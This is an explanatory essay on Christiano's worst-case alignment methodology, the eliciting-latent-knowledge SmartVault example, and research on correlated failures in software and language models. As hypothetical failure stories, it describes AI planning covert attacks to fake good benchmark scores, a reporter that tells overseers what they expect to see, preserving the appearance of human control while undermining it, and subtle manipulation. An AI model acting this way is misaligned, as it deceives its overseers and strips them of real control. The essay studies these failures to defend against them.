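# Failures That Comparison With an Unaligned AI Benchmark Cannot Reveal

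## How an aligned design is compared with an unaligned benchmark

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Paul Christiano, 2018) defines AI alignment as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. This definition concerns only motives. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction or overlook a harmful side effect. Teaching it more about the world would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

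Alignment would be much easier if developers could give up as much performance as they liked. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and lose much of what the AI could do for them. A developer who refuses will probably fall behind one who approves. Christiano thinks this competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem.

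Competitive pressure on AI developers was evident in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, then proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability in November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company gave the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

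Companies can respond by agreeing to accept together whatever they lose by being cautious, which is what OpenAI was asking for. Christiano's research instead tries to make that loss small. To measure it, he compares an aligned design, the training method someone proposes as the safe alternative, with an unaligned benchmark, a specific and possibly unsafe AI training method that the aligned design must match in capability and cost. Because the benchmark is specific, researchers can ask exactly how it would cause trouble and look for a safer variant. They can also see how far the variant falls short of the benchmark. The further it falls short, the more tempting it becomes for everyone to take a chance on the unsafe method.

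### The benchmark of 2018

Christiano described one such benchmark in March 2018 and returned to it in *My research methodology* (2021). It has three parts, which the developer trains side by side.

1. **A model that predicts observations.** The AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. From the record of past actions and observations, this model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions.
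2. **A reward model.** People watch predicted videos, together with the actions that lead to them, and give each a score. A second model learns to predict those scores. The developer mostly shows people the sequences that the system currently rates highest.
3. **A search for highly rated plans.** This part borrows from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One network suggests promising moves and another estimates how well a position will turn out. A tree search uses both to explore possible futures branch by branch, and its findings then serve as training data for the two networks. In the benchmark, the first model plays the part of the board and the reward model keeps the score.

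Christiano thought it plausible that this system, with powerful enough networks, could decisively outcompete humans. (Real AI systems have since developed rather differently.) He also thought it unsafe, mainly because of what the search optimizes for.

The search seeks futures that look good to people on a screen. While plans are simple, people can check the actions themselves. As the system improves, the reasons for many individual actions become incomprehensible, and raters can only judge the predicted results through the cameras' narrow view. What the cameras show is far less constrained than the state of the world, so it will often be easier for a strong search to arrange good images than a good outcome.

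*My research methodology* gives an example. A developer asks the AI to design a new computing cluster. The best-scoring plan changes some configuration files to open security holes that no human would notice. It also sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the tests that measure the cluster's performance, and the scores come out excellent. The predictive model must have predicted all of this, since otherwise it could not have forecast those scores, but the raters see only the scores. Although nobody programmed the system to deceive anyone, the developer used a powerful search to find plans that humans would approve of, and it found a covert attack because covert attacks score well.

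Having the raters try to score something deeper than appearances does not seem to help. They might reward futures in which humans remain in control and can correct mistakes later. But people can at best tell whether they appear to be in control, and if real and apparent control differ even slightly, the AI can sacrifice people's real control to make the future look still better, while preserving the appearance of control. If the raters instead tried to judge directly whether a future is good, they would have to evaluate a whole world from video, perhaps one in the far future and under conditions nobody has lived through.

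Christiano also saw a problem with the networks that guide the search. Many different networks would perform well on the training situations, and many of these would encode goals somewhat different from the intended one. Such a network might learn to appear helpful because appearing helpful serves its own goal. Separately, the reward model could give very high scores to strange inputs that never occurred in training. People could correct these errors by rating the strange inputs and adding them to the data. Christiano worried that if they instead made it harder and harder for the AI to tamper with its own observations, they might end up with a system that could do so only by physically overpowering them.

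Christiano expects this sort of cheating eventually, though he is far from certain and thinks it might take a long time. The story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, which is enough for him to conclude that training on human ratings cannot handle the worst plausible situation.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described this way of working as a game between two roles. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker looks for a counterexample, a plausible story in which the method fails. One person can play both roles. A round goes like this:

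1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case: a hypothetical world, with details only where they affect the outcome.
3. The builder says what model they hope the method will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the method could produce instead.
5. The builder may attack the story, by demanding more detail and looking for inconsistencies, or by arguing that training would find the good model after all.

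The breaker has to find another counterexample if the attack succeeds, and the builder has to find another method if it fails. Christiano and his co-authors hoped the game would end with either a method that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate all the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI works much like the 2018 benchmark. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, a second model imitates how humans would judge the predicted video, and a search picks the actions whose video is judged best. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake can look just as good on camera as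 a plan that stops a thief.

However, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap, or it could not have worked out why the camera would still show a diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about events like this one that its overseers cannot see. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

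The builder first tries the obvious method, which is to attach a second output to the predictor. This output, called the reporter, reuses the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. People cannot supply correct answers about very complicated plans, so the builder trains the reporter only on easy questions. During this stage, a weak AI runs the vault. It may sometimes try to tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that the people watching can always tell. The builder hopes the reporter will generalize well, meaning that it will also behave well on inputs unlike those in training. This could work because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

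For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. It lets one calculate how probable each possibility is, given what one has observed. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. A human has something more like a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

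The builder can now specify precisely the reporter they want, which is called the direct translator. It should look through the predictor's variables, find the diamond, and set the human variable to match. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, it should report that, whatever the camera shows.

In reply, the breaker describes the human simulator, a reporter that ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed. It takes only the actions and the video, calculates what a human would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

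On the training questions, the two reporters agree every time because the builder chose situations that humans judge correctly. The data therefore doesn't favor the direct translator, and which of the two would emerge depends on generalization. When the strong AI then takes over the vault, it finds a swap that no human could detect. The human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the search is again rewarded for fooling the owner.

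That version assumes that the people who label the data never make mistakes. If they do, the data favor the human simulator, because it copies their errors and the direct translator does not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator.

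The builder can still object that no real neural network is a Bayes net, so the test case may be too artificial to count. Christiano and colleagues concede that a real predictor would be much messier, but they reply that Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and that the test case involves no logical or physical contradiction. A method that has to work however the predictor thinks must therefore work here too. They also doubt that messiness would make honesty any easier to train. Their reply seems right for a worst-case test, though it doesn't show how often a real network would become a human simulator.

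The breaker must show three things to win the round outright: that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The fake diamond meets all three conditions. The model can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room", the diamond is plainly gone, and the model predicted the video correctly because it represented the fake. A thief who replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would be a much weaker counterexample, because people could argue about whether a theft had occurred. Christiano and colleagues consider only the clear cases because handling those would, in their view, already be a big step.

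### Two grounds for rejecting a design

The SmartVault round concerns only honesty, but the general rule in *My research methodology* also covers competitiveness. Christiano starts from an unaligned benchmark and rejects a proposed design if he can tell any plausible story in which it is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

Egregious misalignment means that an AI strategically deceives its users and resists their attempts to correct it. The term excludes ordinary errors and misunderstandings. A design is competitive if it is about as capable as the unaligned benchmark and needs few extra resources. For ELK, Christiano and colleagues ask that the modified model take about as much computation to train and time to run as the original model, and do the original task about as well. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark itself needs.

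A convenient measure for this comparison is overhead, the cost of the aligned design divided by the cost of the unaligned benchmark at equal capability. A theoretical argument may show that the overhead has some limit without showing whether it is 1.01 or 101, to use Christiano's figures. If the benchmark costs $100 million to train, an overhead of 1.01 adds $1 million and an overhead of 101 adds $10 billion. Christiano expects researchers will have to measure the overhead, and how it changes as models grow, by experiment.

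In a later round of the SmartVault game, the builder proposes that AI assistants teach humans whatever the SmartVault AI has learned about the world, so that humans can label harder cases correctly. The breaker doesn't dispute that this could work, but points out that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than producing an explanation people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need much less computation than a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the teaching needs far more computation than the benchmark, the method is uncompetitive and the builder loses.

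A design that might pass either test alone can fail when it has to pass both. Christiano's example is iterated amplification, a family of methods in which people judge an AI's plans with the help of AI assistants that break the judgment into smaller pieces. Suppose the AI has learned a model of the world that also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on a particular computer, and that the process that found the model is too large to split into pieces for assistants to check. The model's off-camera predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. A developer who refuses to use the model therefore falls behind the benchmark, but one who uses it may get a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and would have no way to find out.

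Only the competitiveness test is relative to the benchmark. The misalignment test is absolute, so the aligned design fails if there is a plausible story in which it deceives its users and resists correction, even if the benchmark would do the same. A failure that occurs in both systems therefore still counts against the design when it is egregious misalignment.

Both tests miss failures that involve no strategic deception or resistance to correction and do not make the design weaker or more expensive than the benchmark. The simplest example is an honest mistake that both systems make and that affects both equally.

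### Why Christiano works in the worst case

Christiano has several reasons for the severe standard of rejecting a design because of one story about how it could fail. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as developers scale them up. A technique that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, for instance because it relied on people being able to catch the AI misbehaving. Developers may get little warning, and if progress is fast, they may not have time to invent another technique. A method that works in every plausible case would not depend on how those facts turn out.

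He also thinks the harder problem may be easier to work on in some ways. It is often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use very simple cases, since the method has to work in those too, and they can try many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is plausible enough to send him back to look for a new method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, so his bar is low. Some stories do get refuted, at least for a while. One was his story against imitative generalization, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data. The story involved an AI that simulates the world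 atom by atom, which was inconsistent because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then replaced the atoms with a coarser but equally unfamiliar description of the world, which revived the objection.

Other commenters objected to Christiano's optimism. He had called egregious misalignment a strange and extreme failure that good design should be able to prevent, whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. One critic answered that it is the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch a concrete method that avoids it. Christiano compared it to a computer that starts sending every keystroke to a stranger because its owner unzipped a malicious file. He argued that this may well be the default for carelessly written software, but that programmers should still be able to rule it out completely.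 The analogy makes his intuition clear, but it doesn't really answer the critic, because programmers know how to write a safe unzipping program and nobody had an equivalent for AI.

In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that survives the game at 25 to 50 percent. For ELK, he gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. He said his optimism rested largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often get either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. He would have considered such an explanation a valuable consolation prize, because it would identify the hard cases.

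Christiano did not mean this theoretical work to replace experiments. Even for a successful design, he did not expect a proof of safety, only some convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a failure story. After that, developers would have to measure the overhead, collect the data, write and debug the code, and deal with all the ways real training differs from the design on paper. He guessed that this applied work would eventually exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. He wanted the two to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw a good chance, perhaps 50 percent, that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

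Both kinds of work have continued. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator and proposes a practical method, which exposes a language model to many levels of oversight quality during training in the hope that developers can later elicit the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator. Theory at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved some way from the builder's original proposals. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member, speaking for himself, describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would behave catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. He says large parts of the plan are still half-baked. The economic condition remains that the aligned system should carry only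 a manageable "alignment tax", meaning the extra cost of making an AI aligned.

Even a design that passed both of Christiano's tests could leave four kinds of risk in place. It may share a fault with the benchmark that involves no deception and gives neither system an advantage. Developers may build a rival that differs from the benchmark, so a design that is competitive with the benchmark may still fall behind in practice. Even when every system works as intended, serious harm can come from how people deploy AI systems and from how many systems, firms and states interact. Finally, where training could produce either a good model or a bad one, as with the two reporters in the SmartVault, only experiments can show which one it produces.

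## Why faults shared by both systems do not show

Comparing two systems reveals where they differ. Their outputs match when both handle an input correctly and also when both make the same mistake. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs something besides the two systems, such as a known right answer. A developer who asks only whether an aligned design does worse than the unaligned benchmark will therefore miss any failure the two share, however serious.

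Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. To get very reliable programs for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors, some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. Some also suggested testing the programs by running two of them on a huge number of inputs and treating matching outputs as correct, so that nobody had to work out the correct answers by hand. Both proposals depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

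### How often two systems fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers who each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that get x wrong, so θ(x) is 0.5 if half of them do. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls θ(x) the difficulty of x.

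Suppose someone picks two of these programs at random and runs both on x. The programmers worked separately, so the chance that both programs fail on this input is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more, gives the overall rate of joint failure:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how widely θ spreads around its average. The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' overall failure rates, which is how often both would fail if their failures were independent. The variance adds to that rate. It is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. Because some inputs are harder than others, even two programmers who have never met will tend to produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their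 failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. In one software example, there are no errors from any program on about 99% of inputs, and even on the hardest inputs only one program in ten errs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When the calculation accounts for some inputs being harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

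If every output is simply right or wrong, the two programs disagree exactly when one of them fails and the other doesn't:

P(disagree) = E[2θ(1 − θ)]

The quantity 2θ(1 − θ) is largest when θ is 0.5, and it shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1. Inputs that nearly every system gets wrong therefore produce hardly any disagreements. (When many different outputs are possible, two programs can be wrong in different ways, and a comparison then shows that at least one of them has failed.)

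Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.9, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.001. For a million inputs, the expected numbers are:

| | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hard inputs | 8,100 | 1,800 | 100 |
| 990,000 easy inputs | 1 | 1,978 | 988,021 |
| All inputs | 8,101 | 3,778 | 988,121 |

Each system fails on about 1% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 100 inputs per million. In fact, both fail on 8,101 per million, about 81 times as many. That is 68% of the 11,879 inputs on which at least one system fails.

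A comparison exposes only the 3,778 disagreements, and slightly more than half of these are rare failures on easy inputs. A careful tester might still find a clue, since the systems disagree on 18% of the hard inputs but only 0.2% of the easy ones. If θ on the hard inputs were 1 instead of 0.9, both systems would fail on all 10,000 of them and never disagree, so the tester would not have that clue either.

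Adding more systems of the same kind would hardly help. A majority vote among three would fail on about 97% of the hard inputs, because at least two of the three would usually be wrong on each one. The overall failure rate would drop only from 1.00% to 0.97%.

An aligned design and its benchmark come from different training methods, so each needs its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂. The rate of joint failure is then E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, if one method is strong where the other is weak, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the two systems failed independently.

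However, aligned designs usually reuse parts of the benchmark, so a negative covariance is unlikely. In the SmartVault, the honest reporter that the builder wants reads the same predictor that the unsafe version relies on, so any mistaken prediction passes into both. Unlike Eckhardt and Lee's programmers, the two systems are therefore not independent even on a single input, and the formula will tend to underestimate how many failures they share.

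### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It also computes 240 intermediate true-or-false results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 results was wrong.

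The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a fresh set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study. This "gold" program was an outside reference, which a comparison among the 27 alone would have lacked.

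Six of the 27 student programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been only 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the history of the method. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of about 100, where the threshold for rejection was 2.33.

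The pairs behind this total differed widely. Many pairs never failed together, but program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs and on 613 others. Suppose program 20 were the benchmark and program 8 the design being tested. The design would never do worse than the benchmark and would do better 613 times, which looks excellent. A developer who looked only for inputs on which the design did worse would find none of its 323 failures.

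Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and in a preliminary analysis about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computer rounding produced wrong answers in borderline cases. Other students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. This happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but the students remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than on the specification.

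The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students called the experiment a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. In a UCLA study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no published failure rates from the UCLA study, and therefore no test of whether its programs failed independently. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ.

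Later evidence mostly supported Knight and Leveson. They report that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities reached the same conclusion as theirs. John Kelly, one of their critics, took part in that experiment and co-wrote the published account, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, two other NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, also found the independence assumption problematic and argued that no experiment could justify it at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

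The critics were right that small student programs can't show how often industrial programs would fail together. Knight and Leveson had said so themselves and limited their conclusion to the one application they studied. They also didn't claim that voting was useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three, a large improvement but a smaller one than independence would give.

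### From student programs to AI-written ones

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

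Shape of Code counts the joint failures by programming language and finds them on 426 inputs for the Pascal programs, 424 for the Python programs and 424 for the Rust programs. Since there were only 429 such inputs in total, at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages. Writing the program in another language therefore did almost nothing to change which inputs caused joint failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to places where the specification is especially hard or ambiguous, so they blame the specification more than Knight and Leveson did.

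Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Most of the programs must have handled the difficult inputs correctly, or the votes would have been wrong. This is milder than the worked example, where nine in ten systems fail on a hard input.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. That case is closer to an aligned design that starts from the benchmark's own model, although two training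 methods could still make the systems differ more than two samples from one model do.

### Correlated errors in language models

Programs either pass or fail a test, but multiple-choice questions also show whether two systems choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

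Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were an extreme case. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Both got about 22% of all questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Anyone who compared their answers on them would have seen almost perfect agreement and had no reason to suspect an error.

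Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, architecture and size. Both tendencies matter for Christiano's method because a competitive design must be about as capable as the benchmark, and the easiest way to make it so is to build it from the same model and data. If the pattern on these leaderboards carries over, strong designs that pass the competitiveness test will often share many errors with their benchmarks. Nobody has measured this for an actual aligned design and its benchmark, and the leaderboard results come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from running a data center.

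Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. If each is right on 90% of questions and they err independently, they are still both right on 81%. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

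A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means complete agreement. The measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same options count as similar even if their final answers differ. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, because κ was only slightly higher on harder questions.

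Both studies assume that a model answering at random would spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models may choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how strongly models tend toward the same wrong answer on each question, then subtracts the agreement this would produce. On a scale like Goel and colleagues', the remaining agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common and 0.086 for the pairs with the fewest.

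This correction makes sense for finding out which models resemble each other most, but the uncorrected figures are more relevant for judging what a comparison misses. A wrong answer that every model tends to give is just as hard to spot as one that only two of them share. Knight and Leveson likewise held that when two of their programs failed on the same input, the reason did not matter for practical purposes.

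Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, and the human figures come from other research, so the gap is less certain than it appears.

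Figures for pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all the models failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. The 95% interval around the measured rate is wide, from 3% to 8%, and a few of the 17 could be correct answers that the automatic grader rejected. When the models had to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions, all of them failed on 12.7%. Neither voting among the models nor picking the best one for each question could have produced a correct answer in those cases.

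### What an outside reference adds

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial compares two active treatments. Suppose half the patients take a new drug, half take an established one, and both groups improve equally. Both drugs may have worked, or the patients may have been going to recover anyway. Even a drug with a good record can fail to show an effect in a particular trial, for example because many patients didn't take it. Guideline E10 of the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity". Equal results can't establish that a trial has this ability, so the evidence has to come from outside the comparison, either from earlier trials in which the established drug reliably beat a placebo under similar conditions or from a third group of patients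 who take a placebo in the same trial.

The analogy with Christiano's method is limited because the drug trials and software studies compare results from things that already exist, while Christiano compares designs on paper. The breaker can describe a failure that would occur in both systems without running either, and does not sample inputs and count disagreements. The percentages above therefore do not estimate how often a paper test would miss a failure.

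A trial that compares two equally useless drugs can fail to show that neither works. Christiano's test for egregious misalignment is absolute, so deception would still count against a system even if the benchmark deceived its users equally well. But an honest mistake that harms both systems' performance equally can cancel out in the comparison. The breaker may well notice such a mistake but be unable to count it against the design. Alignment theorists set some of these failures aside on purpose, and companies that base release decisions on marginal risk can similarly leave out shared dangers.

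The measurements apply more directly once a design is built. Developers then have to find out whether it is as capable as the benchmark, and they often use another language model to grade the answers. That grader may share the errors it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the graders marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine graders scored 39 models on questions with known answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. Goel and colleagues caution that these correlations don't prove that the similarity caused the higher scores. They could detect the bias only because they had the correct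 answers to check the graders against.

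## What neither system knows, and mistakes made by the humans in charge

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave some shared failures out of the game. In the ELK version, the breaker wins only by describing a model that gives a wrong answer "despite knowing better". Suppose the SmartVault's AI seals the diamond's case with a new resin that slowly gives off a poisonous gas. If the predictor has inferred that the gas will kill the guards, and the reporter still answers that they are safe, the breaker has a counterexample. If the predictor has not inferred this, the reporter gives the same false answer and the guards still die, but the breaker has no counterexample. The unaligned benchmark relies on the same predictor, so it would have chosen the same resin.

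### Ignorance that both systems share

Christiano and colleagues describe a case like this in an early round of the game. The builder asks one person to operate the vault and try to fool another, then has the operator, who knows what really happened, label the data. Occasionally the operator will think of a trick that also fools the predictor. The direct translator then answers wrongly, since it can only report what the predictor has worked out. Christiano and colleagues still want this reporter, because they are looking for a model that is honest about what it knows, and such a model can be wrong.

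Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives no formal definition of knowledge and says not to expect one until someone has solved the problem. An appendix lists signs that together would make a strong case that a model knew the right answer when it gave a wrong one. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the relevant fact, and that the model predicts better because of it. The fake diamond easily passes this test, but a harm that leaves no trace on camera during the period the model predicts may not pass at all. Because training rewards the predictor for matching the video, even a very capable one that knows everything about a theft could know nothing about a gas that makes people ill ten years later.

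Leaving ignorance out is reasonable for a research problem. No way of training a reporter can extract knowledge that isn't there, and a breaker who could win by pointing to something no model knows would defeat every method. But this means a design can survive every round and still be no safer than its predictor's knowledge allows. More capable models should know about more dangers, but they will also take actions that create new ones, and comparing two equally ignorant systems doesn't show which will happen faster.

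### Narrow elicitation

The game excludes even some things the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means honest answers to questions that already make sense to the human and have a clear right answer for anyone who understands what is happening. They accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10. He says 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. If Alice asks an AI why Bob said 7, "randomness" is an acceptable answer. She had no further explanation in mind, and to her the machines are no different from any other detail of brain chemistry that she doesn't understand.

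Now she asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time she does have an explanation in mind, which is that he knows the answer and is giving it honestly. If someone has removed the part of his brain that knew the answer, and a machine is working it out for him, an AI that says he learned it in school has clearly failed.

Another example is an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a solid object. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, it should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair looks the same. But if someone took the chair away at 7:05 and put a carefully chosen copy in its place, the AI must not say that nothing happened. It doesn't need to explain the swap, and Christiano and colleagues would even let it attribute the resemblance to chance.

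The same standard applies to people. If a camera shows happy humans, the owner wants to know that they are the same humans, and that nobody has replaced them with a film, automata or actors. In a comment on ARC's announcement of the work, Ajeya Cotra explained that a thief's technology may be far beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. If it becomes unclear whether humans are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to be right about the unclear cases.

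Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the announcement, was happy with picking out some judgments at which humans are basically competent, but less happy with assuming that they are competent at every judgment that matters until something goes wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, the ARC team conceded that it had no precise definition of an unambiguous case, but thought it easy to find cases nobody would dispute where the known methods still fail. That is a good reason to start with the clear cases, but it doesn't settle Steiner's worry about what happens once a method handles all of them.

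### Manipulation too subtle to ask about

The machines in Bob's brain would matter a great deal if they influenced more than random numbers. A person who sees a prediction of themselves 24 hours from now can check that their future self has eaten and hasn't been shot. They can't necessarily tell whether someone has talked them into a position they wouldn't really endorse, or whether a virus has begun to change their values. Narrow questions don't help, because influence that works in ways people don't understand looks like noise to them.

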